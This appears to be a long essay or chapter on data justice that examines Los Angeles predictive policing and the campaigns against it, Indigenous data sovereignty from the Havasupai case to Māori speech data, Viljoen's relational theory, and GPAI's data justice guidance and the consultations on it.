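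The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* reports that a fifth of the people listed as "chronic offenders" had no previous arrests or police contact, and that nearly half were Black in a city where fewer than one in ten residents are. The racial gap would probably shrink if the lists were compared with arrests for violent crime instead of with the whole population, but that wouldn't explain why people with no record were listed. The coalition also counts six men and boys, all Black or Latino, whom police killed in or around LASER zones in six months of 2016. Police had chosen the zones partly for their violence, so measuring how much the programme contributed to the deaths would require a comparison with similar areas.

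LASER ended in April 2019 and PredPol a year later. The police chief, Michel Moore, said the department dropped PredPol because of the pandemic's effect on the budget. The same month, the department announced Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, a framework it said would improve measurement, efficiency and accountability. PredPol's makers renamed the company Geolitica and changed its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing". SoundThinking, another police technology firm, has since absorbed it.

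The coalition concluded that the police were still using the method under a new name. The slogans are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it. The better test would be whether officers kept stopping the same people on the same streets.

### What a federal privacy law would have changed

The United States had no general federal privacy law during any of these campaigns, and still had none at the end of 2025. The bills that came closest, in 2022 and 2024, never got a vote in the full House of Representatives. Separate federal laws cover things like medical records, credit reports and the files of federal agencies, and many states have their own privacy laws. California's applies to businesses, so it doesn't cover the police.

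The lack of a federal privacy law made less difference to LASER than one might expect, because the 2022 and 2024 bills both exempted government bodies and their contractors. The GDPR also excludes policing, but a separate 2016 EU directive covers it and requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, suspects from other people and facts from officers' opinions. Someone given points for a supposed gang affiliation could have used that rule, and a European regulator could have asked what the lists were for. Neither law would have done much about PredPol, because a forecast about a few street corners isn't information about an identifiable person.

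Gangadharan describes Jill, a woman in a computer class for low-income adults, who searched for her own name online for the first time and found an old arrest record as the first result. She would have gained more from the GDPR than from American law. Under Article 10 of the GDPR, only an official authority may keep a comprehensive register of criminal convictions, and others may process such data only where the law authorises it with safeguards. American credit reporting law generally stops background-check companies from reporting arrests after seven years, but it sets no limit for convictions.

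The Los Angeles coalition had no data protection regulator to complain to, so it used public hearings and public records requests. European groups have been able to challenge welfare algorithms in court, as in the Dutch case.

### Algorithmic Ecology

In 2020 the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and the activist group Free Radicals published Algorithmic Ecology, a method for mapping the people and beliefs behind a piece of software. It grew out of their work against PredPol in Skid Row. In Broken Pencil's *cut along the black lines*, they explain that they wanted to show how such systems are rooted in a setting before anyone uses them. An organiser starts by finding out who created the algorithm, who wrote the code, who benefits, and what beliefs it depends on.

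For PredPol, the map would include the academics who designed the software and the university that Architecture of Surveillance's *Predpol* names as the company's lead early investor. It would also include the police who supplied the crime reports, and the idea that sending officers is the way to deal with a troubled street. A campaign can then put pressure on the university as well as the police. This is a practical advantage over a privacy complaint, which needs a person whose data was misused.

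Its definition of an algorithm is more doubtful. As Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero report it, an algorithm puts the beliefs of powerful institutions into practice to have an "intended community impact". The word "intended" excludes accidents. If the police put a man on a list because an analyst misread his file, the definition makes the error look like policy, and an organiser might not realise that a single letter could correct it.

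The map also shows why the coalition wants to abolish these systems instead of correcting them. Removing people with no record from the chronic offender lists, training the analysts properly and publishing the scoring rules would give the police a more accurate list of people to pursue. The coalition considers the purpose of the lists harmful, so in its view greater accuracy would make the harm worse. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero connect this position with a wider call to "abolish big data" as a means of profiling people and to spend the money on their communities.

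The coalition thinks that reform helps the police absorb criticism. It points out that the Vera Institute of Justice, a reform organisation, had promoted LASER as a model for other cities, and that the police cited this to defend the programme. New York's POST Act of 2020 lets the police write the policies for their own surveillance tools, and within months its supporters were calling it weak. In emails that the coalition obtained, an advocate of a similar law for Los Angeles told the police that under his model "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected". An approval process is hard to defend as a safeguard if it never rejects a proposal, though some proposals may have been changed before approval or never submitted.

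But the coalition also used the tools of reform. It had asked for the inspector general's audit, and it got those emails because public records law required the police to release them. An abolitionist could answer that the audit mattered only because a movement was ready to use it, which is probably true of most audits.

### Can people afford to refuse?

Academics call this position refusal. James, Hynes and colleagues (2023), in *From access and transparency to refusal*, compare it with two milder responses to government algorithms, which are giving more people access to technology and making it more transparent. They think both can leave the underlying relationship unchanged. New York's free Wi-Fi kiosks gave poorer neighbourhoods a connection, but a critic they cite thinks the real goal was to collect and sell users' data. Telling people how an algorithm works does little for someone who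 can't contest the result or do without the service.

James and colleagues' example of refusal is Sidewalk Toronto, a plan by Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs for a waterfront district full of sensors. About 30 residents started a campaign to make "No" an option, and it grew to more than 1,000 people. They argue that full transparency would not have met the residents' objection to a company running part of the city. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020 and, like the Los Angeles police chief a few weeks earlier, gave the pandemic as the reason. It is hard to say how much campaigners contributed to either result.

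Refusal is much harder for one person than for a city. Gangadharan found that people corrected their records with great effort, fed false information into systems or left social media. Mika could not refuse her annual review without losing her home. James and colleagues accept that opting out of government services is hard and that marginalised people have limited capacity to refuse. The engineers who build the systems may be best placed to refuse. Gangadharan doesn't recommend giving up technology, according to a University of Cambridge notice for one of her talks.

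It matters who loses out when a system is scrapped. The people on the chronic offender lists did not benefit from them, so they lost nothing when the lists ended. Residents who feared violent crime might have lost some protection, but the police had years to show that their forecasts reduced crime and couldn't. Welfare is harder, because a housing office has to find out somehow who qualifies. If it scraps its software, it may go back to a caseworker's judgement, which can be just as intrusive and harder to check. Welfare campaigners would do better to demand the service on easier terms, for example with a review every five years, than to reject the system outright. The Detroit guidelines follow this approach, and the same residents can support them and still want the police lists abolished.

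### Exit, voice and five ideas of data justice

Azadeh Akbari, in *The politics of data justice*, doubts that this choice is as free as it looks. She draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote in 1970 that people unhappy with a firm or organisation can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Akbari thinks that most participatory proposals for data justice offer the same two options, and assume that people are free to decide and that data systems have not already changed them. Someone who has spent years proving her poverty to officials may no longer expect anyone to listen. Under an authoritarian government, complaining may be dangerous and leaving impossible.

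Akbari sorts the field into five conceptions of data justice, and the people and groups described so far fit them roughly as follows:

- **Social justice** treats data as part of older struggles over race, class and poverty, as the Cardiff researchers and the Los Angeles coalition do.
- **Capabilities** is Sen's idea and the source of much in Taylor's pillars.
- **Structural** accounts include Heeks's.
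- **Sphere transgression** comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that an advantage in one area of life should not buy advantages in others.
- **Abnormality** is Fraser's term for disputes in which people can't agree on the answers to her three questions.

Sphere transgression fits the Our Data Bodies interviews best, although the residents didn't use the term. A court had already dealt with Jill's bad cheques, and employers were punishing her for them again. The idea also gives a clearer rule than the others, because a legislature can prohibit landlords from rejecting tenants because of a water shut-off. It is less useful for assessing LASER, where the police used police records for policing.

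Akbari wants to go beyond all five. In her view, datafication treats people as less than human, and the language of privacy, data protection and digital harm is too weak to describe this. Her remedy draws on Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator who taught poor adults to read by having them discuss the causes of their own situation. The DiscoTechs and the *Digital Defense Playbook* already take a similar approach, with residents teaching one another what officials do with their records.

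The exit-or-voice criticism fits the Detroit survey better than the Los Angeles campaign. Nobody could remove themselves from a chronic offender list, and although the coalition used its voice at public hearings, it did so to end the programme for everyone. Freire's methods can prepare people to make such a demand, but the coalition also needed a commission that was required to meet in public.

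## Indigenous peoples' claims to govern data about them

The Los Angeles coalition had to fight the police's records from outside, through public hearings and records requests, but the Havasupai, a people of about 650 at the bottom of the Grand Canyon in Arizona, had their own government. In May 2003 that government banished all Arizona State University (ASU) employees from the reservation after learning that researchers had used blood that members gave for a diabetes study in other research.

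### What the Havasupai agreed to

In 1989 a member of the Havasupai tribe, worried about how many people had diabetes, asked for help from John Martin, an ASU anthropologist who had worked with the tribe since 1963. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested, though he didn't rule it out. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), she almost immediately applied for a grant to study schizophrenia in the tribe, and received it. The court had to read the facts in the Havasupai's favour at that stage of the case, but it took most of them from an inquiry that the university's board had paid for.

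The Havasupai tribal council authorised research on diabetes in May 1990. About 100 people gave blood that June and about 130 more between 1991 and 1994, according to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*. The researchers soon decided that diabetes was spreading too fast through the tribe for genes to explain it. Scientists at Arizona State University and elsewhere kept using the samples for work that included at least four doctoral dissertations. Some of this work dealt with inbreeding, and some with ancient migration from Asia to North America. In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai student who had given blood, heard a doctoral candidate present one of the dissertations. She asked whether the donors had given permission and got no clear answer.

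The one-page consent form gave the purpose as "to study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Sterling (2011), in *Genetic Research among the Havasupai*, adds that most of those who signed had not finished high school, many spoke English as a second language, and all believed the research was about diabetes. Kelly Lowenberg, in Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*, thought the wording would permit the later studies, but said a form is only part of the evidence of what people agreed to, along with what the researchers told them. She is right that the wording covers research on schizophrenia, which is a behavioural or medical disorder, but it doesn't cover research on migration, because the route a people's ancestors took to Arizona isn't the cause of a disorder.

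People still dispute how much schizophrenia research took place. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Havasupai, HeLa, and the Fallacy of Neutral Science* recounts an argument between the science writer Ricki Lewis and the anthropologist Jonathan Marks. Lewis interviewed Markow and concluded that the alleged wrongs never happened. Marks pointed to the grant application and said that Markow could not produce the consent forms she claimed to have obtained. Markow's side has maintained that the official inquiry found no misconduct.

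### The lawsuit and the settlement

The Tribe offered to settle for $50 million, and 52 members brought a separate suit. A federal court dismissed the claims the Tribe had made on its members' behalf and its claim for invasion of privacy. In 2008 the state appeals court revived both suits, but it ruled only on whether the Havasupai had given the state proper notice. The Tribe's notice had accused the university of invading "the cultural and religious privacy of the Havasupai Tribe". To explain why misuse of a blood sample naturally causes injury, the judges cited cases involving workers whose employer had secretly tested them for syphilis and a student whose school had tested him for HIV. Both cases concern people who lost control of their own test results, which isn't quite what the Tribe was complaining about.

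The university settled in April 2010, paying 41 tribe members $700,000, or about $17,000 each (Mello and Wolf, 2010, *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*). It also returned the blood and promised scholarships and help in getting federal money for a clinic. Sterling puts the university's reported legal costs at $1.7 million, more than twice what it paid the donors. Because no court ruled on consent, Mello and Wolf think the case left open what donors must agree to before researchers can store their samples for unrelated studies.

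### Harm to people who never gave blood

For the Havasupai, the word "inbreeding" implied sex between blood relatives, which is taboo. The migration research contradicted their belief that they had always lived in the canyon. PLOS Blogs' *HeLa, the Havasupai, and Informed Consent* (2013), which is otherwise sympathetic to Markow, calls these studies devastating to the tribe. The studies were about all 650 Havasupai, including the roughly 400 who had never given a sample, and keeping donors' names secret would not have reduced the harm.

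Lowenberg suggested letting donors choose between any research, diabetes research only, and nothing beyond the present study. This would have been a much better form. But if 40 donors had ticked "any research", their samples would have been enough for a paper on the ancestry of the whole tribe, including the other 610 people. The researchers could have published it while respecting every donor's choice. A consent form lists the risks to the person signing it, but not the risks to her neighbours, who never see the form.

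Removing donors' names doesn't protect the group either. American regulators don't apply the rules on human subjects to research on samples with no link to identifiable people, but a group can still suffer stigma if the samples keep its name, as *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out. The GDPR gives rights to individual data subjects, and it would have protected the donors better than a one-page form did. But it generally treats scientific research with safeguards as compatible with the purpose the data were first collected for, so even a donor might have struggled to stop the migration study.

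### OCAP

First Nations, the Indigenous peoples of Canada other than the Inuit and Métis, began working on this problem before the Havasupai learned of the misuse. In 1998 the committee running a national health survey adopted principles of ownership, control and access, and soon added possession to form the acronym OCAP. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP* lists the Havasupai study among the motives for the principles. That motive must have been added in hindsight, since the misuse came to light five years after the principles were first adopted. The Centre also mentions a Canadian case, in which a researcher collected blood from the Nuu-chah-nulth people of Vancouver Island in the 1980s to study arthritis and later used it to study their ancestry.

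Suppose a health survey asks 300 households in one community about drinking. Under the ownership principle, the results belong to the community as a whole, much as a person's details are supposed to belong to that person. Control means the community can take part in every stage, from choosing the questions to approving the report. Access means it can see the results wherever they are held and decide who else can see them. Possession means physical control of the data, such as keeping the files on the community's own server. If a university has the only copy, the community depends on the university's goodwill to exercise the other three principles.

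The comparison with individual ownership is shaky, since the GDPR doesn't make individuals owners either. The Centre's more important point is that no Western law recognises a community's rights in information about it. First Nations have therefore relied mostly on their own privacy laws, research review committees and data-sharing agreements. These can work well because a researcher who wants to interview people on a reserve needs the community's cooperation, but they are much less useful against someone who already has the data.

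### Te Mana Raraunga

In Aotearoa New Zealand the main statement comes from Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data sovereignty network that researchers and practitioners set up in October 2015. Its *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018) base Māori rights in data on Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown, and on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Māori therefore claim control of data on political grounds, because they governed themselves before the state that now collects the data existed, rather than because they share statistical characteristics.

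The network defines Māori data as information "about or from" Māori people, language, culture, resources or environments, as quoted in *The principles of Māori data sovereignty*, a government page from the Tertiary Education Commission. This is much broader than personal data and would include a nitrate reading from a river or a recording of a song whose composer died a century ago.

Under the more practical principles, records should note where data came from and why they were collected, and data should stay in New Zealand where possible. Others would have applied directly to the Havasupai papers, such as the principle that analysts should avoid work that stigmatises Māori. Māori would also decide which data are open to everyone and which are restricted.

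### CARE and FAIR

Indigenous networks from several countries, working through an international body, the Research Data Alliance, wrote a common set of principles. Carroll and colleagues (2020) published them as CARE, which stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They chose the acronym to complement FAIR, a 2016 set of principles under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Many funders and journals now apply FAIR.

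To make the Havasupai genetic data FAIR, a university would give the file a permanent identifier, list it in a searchable index, use a standard format, and attach a licence and a record of how the data came about. FAIR lets the university restrict access to the file as long as the conditions for getting it are clear, but doesn't require the university to ask the Havasupai before setting those conditions.

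| CARE principle | What it would have meant for the Havasupai samples |
|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The tribe gains something from the research, such as useful findings about diabetes |
| Authority to control | The tribal council decides on any new use |
| Responsibility | Researchers report back on what they are doing and help members learn to do such work themselves |
| Ethics | The Havasupai's own view of harm counts, including harm from uses nobody has yet thought of |

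The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* criticizes FAIR for making sharing easier "while ignoring power differentials and historical contexts". This criticism is reasonable and close to Johnson's criticism of open data, but FAIR is much easier to check than CARE. A librarian can see in a minute whether a dataset has an identifier, whereas CARE doesn't specify how much benefit is enough or who should judge. Both sets of principles apply to the record of origin, which could name the tribal council and give a way to contact it.

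### Māori speech and AI training

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is the best-known example of such control over data for AI. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. It used the recordings to build software that transcribes the Māori language with about 92% accuracy. Te Hiku refused an American company's offer to pay for recordings by the hour. It shares its data and tools under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which users need its permission and their projects should benefit Māori.

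In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system trained partly on 1,381 hours of Māori audio, over four times as much as people had recorded for Te Hiku in those ten days. Nobody had asked Māori as a people, and Te Hiku's staff called it colonisation. Their licence couldn't help, because it binds only those who get recordings from Te Hiku. Te Hiku could refuse to sell its own recordings but couldn't take back what was already on the web, so possession matters as much for speech as it does for health surveys.

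*Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that the technologist Amber Craig, speaking at the Indigenous Tech Summit in November 2026, urged Māori to keep data away from companies that "don't care about us". Craig describes information as a living treasure that people look after but don't own, which differs from the principle of ownership in OCAP. *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (Nichols, 2026) describes a meeting at the AI institute Mila in Montréal, where Indigenous technologists discussed how to build AI without extracting communities' data. Tribal leaders in the United States have started to speak of protecting their "digital land" (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Through data governance, tribes protect "digital land" and build tribal economies*, 2026).

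Formal rules have adopted parts of these principles. In 2025 the engineering body IEEE published a recommended practice for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data. It is voluntary, and would mainly help developers who already want to ask permission. New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code, in force since November 2025, is binding. It requires organisations to weigh the cultural effects on Māori before collecting face scans or other biometrics, but not to get any Māori body's agreement. The code therefore recognises collective harm without giving Māori authority to control the data.

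### Viljoen's relational theory

Salomé Viljoen's theory, published in the Yale Law Journal in 2021, explains why these problems aren't peculiar to Indigenous peoples. She distinguishes two kinds of relation. A vertical relation connects a person with the organisation that collects her data, such as a blood donor and a university. Horizontal relations connect her with everyone who shares a relevant feature with her, because an organisation can apply what it learns from her data to them. Most data law covers the vertical kind, but organisations collect data largely because of the horizontal kind. A university that collects 200 blood samples, for example, usually wants to learn about the group the donors belong to.

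Suppose that 200 of a village's 650 people give blood, and a laboratory finds that 120 of them, or 60%, carry a gene variant that raises the risk of a disease. If the donors are a fair sample, about 270 of the other 450 people also carry it, and the true number very probably lies between 235 and 305. A life insurer that reads the published paper could raise its prices for the whole village, including the people who refused to take part.

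If a donor who carries the variant regrets donating and has her sample destroyed, the laboratory is left with 119 carriers among 199 people, and its estimate falls from 60% to 59.8%. Even if half the donors withdrew, the estimate would probably stay near 60%, though it would be less certain. The right to withdraw therefore lets donors control their own samples but gives each of them almost no control over what the laboratory learns from the samples as a whole.

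Viljoen thinks this undermines the two most popular kinds of reform. Some reformers would let people sell their data, but paying the donor does nothing for her neighbour. Others would strengthen each person's rights to consent and refuse, but that doesn't protect the neighbour either. Viljoen therefore wants democratic control of data, an idea Dencik borrowed from her. Horizontal relations can also do good. If the same paper led a clinic to screen the village, the people who refused to give blood would benefit too, so letting any one of them veto the study would be just as unfair.

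The theory doesn't settle who should decide for the village. Bioethicists have a similar debate about vaccine research in which scientists deliberately infect volunteers, who might then infect bystanders. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* considers whether such research should also require the community's consent. A committee could instead enforce a limit on the risk to bystanders. This works for infection because outsiders can estimate the risk, but it works less well for a study of a tribe's origins, which outsiders may not see as harmful.

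### Who speaks for the group?

The Havasupai tribal council had agreed only to diabetes research. Because the United States recognises it as a government, the council could demand an inquiry, banish the university and sue.

Other groups can't identify their representatives as easily. Nobody elected Te Mana Raraunga, whose principles many institutions now cite. Māori also belong to iwi (tribes), hapū (smaller kin groups within them) and extended families, and each may have a claim to the same information. Clark, Kukutai and colleagues (2025) wrote advice for hapū that want to govern their own data, especially genealogies. These are hard to govern because one cousin can put a family tree online that names fifty relatives who have never discussed it.

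Most groups that data systems create are in a much weaker position than Indigenous peoples. Gandy's "recent movers", for example, have no council, history or meeting place. The Indigenous model depends on institutions that existed before the database, so it can't simply be extended to such groups. A union or tenants' association comes closer, but a union speaks for its members, and an employer's software also scores people who haven't joined.

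Group control can also protect leaders from scrutiny by their own people. A council that can refuse health research can also refuse research on a water supply it mismanaged. The wide definition of Māori data increases this risk because it covers information about a group as well as information from it. A newspaper that analyses the census is using information about Māori, and few people would want it to need permission. The Havasupai had a narrower and stronger claim, because they gave blood for one purpose and the university used it for another. Lewis objected, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, that science deals in evidence, not belief. But the tribe's claim didn't depend on whether the migration theory was true, and archaeologists could still study the theory without the blood.

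Researchers often fear that group control will end research. In *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* (2021), Credo and Ingram, two Diné (Navajo) scientists, describe projects that went ahead under such control. One community wanted to know whether land near an old uranium mine was safe to farm. Its council approved the study at a public meeting, a local representative attended every sampling, and the scientists presented the results at another meeting. The uranium levels were normal. Credo and Ingram are describing their own projects, and soil is a less sensitive subject than blood, but the projects show that a tribe can own the data and still get an answer within a few months.

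### A member who disagrees

The Navajo Nation put a moratorium on genetic research in 2002. It was still in force in 2024, according to Biomedical Odyssey's *The Future of Genomic Justice for Marginalized Communities* (2024), which warns that Navajo people could miss out on medicine tailored to their genes. Indigenous people make up less than 0.05% of participants in genetic research worldwide, and *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, a survey of Navajo community members, notes that little is known about what tribal communities think of it. A tribal government can therefore refuse research on behalf of people whose views are largely unknown.

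A Navajo woman whose son has a rare inherited disease might want researchers to study it, but the moratorium prevents them from doing so on the reservation. If she volunteers at a hospital in Phoenix, the tribe can't easily stop her, but her genome will reveal something about her relatives at home. She and the tribe both have serious claims, and hers is more urgent. A tribe could meet most of her claim by allowing exceptions for families with a known disease, provided the researchers don't use the samples for anything else.

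A member of an Indigenous group should be able to refuse to take part in a study that the group's council has approved. Under the GDPR, which protects the Sámi people of Finland and Sweden like everyone else there, a council can't consent on a member's behalf. A Sámi institution that decided how to use a member's health records would be the data controller and would have to let her see them. Group control can therefore be added to individual rights, for example by requiring permission from both the donor and the council for a new use of stored blood. *From biocolonialism to emancipation*, a discussion of research with Indigenous Australians, supports requiring both because a group's permission also protects members who are not in the study.

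Collective and individual rights can still conflict. Under Te Mana Raraunga's principles, collective Māori rights will in some contexts prevail over those of individuals, including their privacy rights. Suppose a woman asks her hapū to delete her from its genealogy after a family quarrel. Her name is her personal information, but removing it would also break the recorded link between her children and their ancestors. The hapū could hide her entry from other people and keep the link for her descendants. If she insisted on complete deletion, someone would have to choose between her interests and her children's, and neither CARE nor data protection law was written for that kind of dispute.

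## The Global Partnership on AI's attempt to turn data justice into policy

In 2021 the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, tried to produce guidance on data justice that officials in any country could use. Indigenous networks, by contrast, wrote their data principles for particular peoples. Fourteen countries and the European Union had founded GPAI in 2020 to bring AI research closer to practice.

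### Who wrote the guidance

GPAI's centre of expertise in Montréal commissioned the project together with GPAI's working group on data governance, a panel of outside experts. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, did the research. The project and most of its reports are titled Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice.

A British government grant then paid for 12 partner organisations to try out the ideas in their own countries, according to the Alan Turing Institute's interim report *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2021). About 40 organisations applied, and six members of the working group chose four from Africa, three from Asia, three from Latin America and two from Oceania. They included a women's network in Uganda, a Māori training academy in New Zealand and an open data company in Shanghai. Each partner was to interview ten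 people and hold a workshop for 25. The AI Standards Hub's *Advancing data justice* reports a final total of more than 120 interviews and 12 workshops.

The Turing team published draft guides for policymakers, software developers and affected communities in March 2022 and took comments until May. That November, GPAI released the final versions along with two shorter primers by other authors and a policy brief.

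GPAI's member governments never endorsed the content of the reports. Each report has a notice that its opinions are those of the experts who worked on it. None of the founding members was African, so the four African partners were commenting on advice from a body that their own governments hadn't joined.

### What was wrong with the earlier work

*Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, the project's literature review (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), credits the researchers at Cardiff and Tilburg with moving the debate beyond privacy and security. But it criticises this first wave of work for being mostly Western in both the problems it chose and the remedies it considered. The work hardly drew on ideas of the person as part of a community, such as the southern African idea of *ubuntu*. Leslie and colleagues also thought it had concentrated too much on how states watch people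 and how companies profit from their data, which they believed can hide older causes of injustice such as colonial rule and racism.

The project's Indian report, *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (R A and Sulfath, 2022), gives the example of the citizenship register in the north-eastern state of Assam, which left out 1.9 million people. Applicants had to show they were descended from someone on an early list, such as a 1951 register. Software built family trees from the applications and compared them. A researcher from Assam's Bengali Muslim community told the interviewers that hundreds of relatives might have to spell a name or address the same way, and that small variations led to exclusion.

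The 1951 register had only partly covered the river islands where many Bengali Muslims lived, so a family could lose its place on the new register because a clerk had missed its island almost 70 years earlier. Better software would not have fixed that. Understanding these exclusions also requires knowing that the colonial government brought these families' ancestors to Assam as labourers, and that their neighbours have long treated them as foreigners.

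The charge of Western bias is partly fair. The main research centres were in Europe, and most of the theory came from European and American philosophers. But Heeks had worked on land records and slum maps, and Taylor had based her account on the tension people in poorer countries face between being counted and being left alone. Leslie and colleagues accept that Heeks's choice of subject is an exception, but they still consider his idea of justice Western.

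The primer GPAI published a few months after the literature review is less convincing when it criticizes theorists for saying too little about economics. Dencik and her colleagues had already defined data justice in terms of both social and economic claims.

### The six pillars

*Data Justice in Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2025), the final guide for policymakers, proposes six "pillars" to guide people's thinking. The guide is dated November 2022, and the OECD put it online in 2025. Leslie, Katell and colleagues write that the pillars are not "part of a definition per se", because what data justice requires depends on the place. About a dozen pages of questions follow, and the table paraphrases one for each pillar.

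| Pillar | Concern | A question for a policymaker |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Who controls data and the equipment for using them | Who controls the connections, computers and data in my area of policy, and what are their interests? |
| Equity | Whether anyone should collect or use the data at all | Could the communities affected by this system contest it? |
| Access | Who benefits from data, given the poverty and discrimination people already face | Am I working on the injustices that affected people consider most important? |
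| Identity | The categories that data systems put people in | Can people contest or correct the way data describe who they are? |
| Participation | Who makes the decisions | Do affected people help to decide which uses of data are unacceptable? |
| Knowledge | Whose understanding counts | Does what people know from their own lives shape the data that others collect about them? |

An official in the city that scores rent claims for fraud could learn from these questions. Asking about identity, she might discover that the form has no box for a woman who lives with her sister. Asking about access, she would have to think about people who qualify but give up on the website. Asking about power would lead her to the company that sells the software, and asking about equity would make her consider whether the city should score claimants at all.

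Data protection law would prompt some of these questions for the city, which must assess whether its system is necessary and proportionate. But the assessment covers risks from processing personal data, so it could easily overlook someone who has no file in the system because she never managed to submit a claim.

Leslie and colleagues call the questions "reflective tools" and don't expect an official to have an answer to every one. Many begin with how the reader can "advance policies, standards, law, and regulation" towards some good end, which takes a good deal of influence, and most of the questions are of little use to the clerk who designs the rent form.

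### How the pillars fared in consultation

CIPESA, a Ugandan research group on technology policy, consulted 25 people from ten countries, including lawyers, regulators, developers and disability campaigners. CIPESA's *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022) gives the number of countries as 11, but it lists Uganda twice. Some respondents already knew the idea of data justice, and one recited part of Taylor's definition. Others were unsure what it meant, and some of these considered it a "Western concept".

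The respondents agreed that it was necessary to map who has power over data, but they had more doubts about whether officials could act on the rest. Regulators and ministries were short of money and skilled staff, so respondents thought it impractical to expect them to reflect on every decision about data. They described the access pillar as policymakers' least urgent concern. They also noticed that it relies partly on people who gain from a biased system to start changing it, though those people have little reason to.

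One respondent had seen international charities design a survey in their own offices and then hire local people to collect the answers, so as to show "participatory inclusion". Several respondents thought communities should have a real say, but the report concludes that involving people who don't know how data are governed would be "of little value". This is a harsh judgement, because a woman who has lost her benefits can explain what went wrong without training in data governance, though she may need that training to help write the law.

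The equity pillar warns officials against data that describe a community only by its problems. CIPESA's example is a Ugandan health survey that asks when a husband is justified in beating his wife. In some years over half of the respondents, most of them women, gave at least one reason. CIPESA presents this as a harmful focus on the negative. But one respondent, who liked the idea of measuring a community's strengths, said it was sometimes important to present data as they are, "regardless of the unpleasant findings". That seems right for this survey. How officials use the answers matters more than whether they are flattering, and a government that stopped asking would find it harder to tell whether its campaigns against domestic violence were working.

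In India, R A and Sulfath, of the Digital Empowerment Foundation, interviewed 12 people, though elsewhere in their report they count 11 interviews. Most respondents found the full set of questions overwhelming, so the researchers prepared a shorter one. Policymakers were the hardest group to reach. Most refused to talk, and those who did mostly agreed politely that injustices were possible. All 12 interviewees had at least a bachelor's degree, including those who spoke for affected communities. A worker at a Delhi homeless shelter explained that many homeless people with tuberculosis can't get a 500-rupee nutrition payment because they have no bank account or patient number, but the researchers didn't interview anyone who had missed the payment.

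The samples are small, and neither group of interviewees can represent public opinion. The interviews are better evidence of the guide's faults. The project had selected and funded the organisations, so they had some reason to be kind, yet they were often critical.

Leslie and colleagues printed the criticism in an annex to the final guide. The Pakistani partner reported that Urdu has no word for "data". In New Zealand, the word "justice" reminded some people of police and courts that had mistreated them. Respondents there also suspected that a British institution wanted to extract knowledge from a people Britain had colonised. The New Zealand partner objected to the project's move away from data protection, which remains central where a violent state uses data against its own people. The Ugandan women's network pointed out that many governments don't enforce the privacy laws they have. EngageMedia,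 which works across South-East Asia, wanted ways to hold people responsible and get redress. Leslie and colleagues agreed that their work "could do more" on this.

### Who owns the value of data?

The two primers cover much of the same ground. Howson and Gillwald condensed the Turing Institute's work into the primer on social justice, which deals with discrimination, misleading categories and people's say in decisions. It calls for collective rights as well as individual ones, and the distribution of economic value is the last of its eight themes. In the other primer, the distribution of value is the main issue.

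*A Primer on Data and Economic Justice* (Singh and Gurumurthy, 2022), written for the Indian research and advocacy group IT for Change, argues that every age has a key resource, such as land in farming societies and factories in industrial ones, and that economic justice depends on who controls it. In a digital economy that resource is data, because companies use it to build the systems that run whole industries. Announcing the primer on a mailing list, Parminder Jeet Singh (2022) complained that data governance was still almost entirely about protection from harm. He wanted the people whom data describes, and those who work with it, to have positive rights to its value.

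Singh and Gurumurthy propose four such rights, which both individuals and groups would hold. For example, sensors on the tractors of 1,000 farmers might send soil and harvest data to a company that sells advice on when to sow.

- **Benefit:** the farmers would share in what the company earns from the data, and the company could not use them to the farmers' economic harm, for example by helping a seed supplier to raise prices.
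- **Access:** a farmers' co-operative could have the data moved to another service of its choice.
- **Representation:** the farmers could insist that the data describe them properly, or stay out of them.
- **Governance:** they would help to decide how the company uses the data and runs the system built on them.

They took this list partly from Taylor's pillars but dropped non-discrimination. One of their reasons is that AI "does nothing if not discriminate", so the issue is whether a distinction is fair, which the right to benefit and avoid harm on their list already covers. This works for the farmers but less well for the trans people whom the Assam register left out because their documents were missing or inconsistent. These people were denied recognition as citizens, and that harm is mostly not financial.

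Singh and Gurumurthy argue for sharing the value of data with communities, though they accept that people mostly don't create data through work or invention, the usual grounds for payment. They compare data instead with minerals, for which communities can receive royalties although nobody made the ore. They say a community's claim to data is even stronger because the data would not exist without the community, which produced them in common and "therefore should" own them in common.

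That conclusion doesn't follow so easily. Speakers of a language also produce it in common, and few people think this entitles them to royalties from a dictionary. The comparison with minerals is also weak because a buyer who takes a tonne of ore leaves less for everyone else, while the co-operative and the company can use the same harvest data at once. Giving the farmers access would therefore take less from the company than giving them ownership, and access may be enough for them to set up a competing service.

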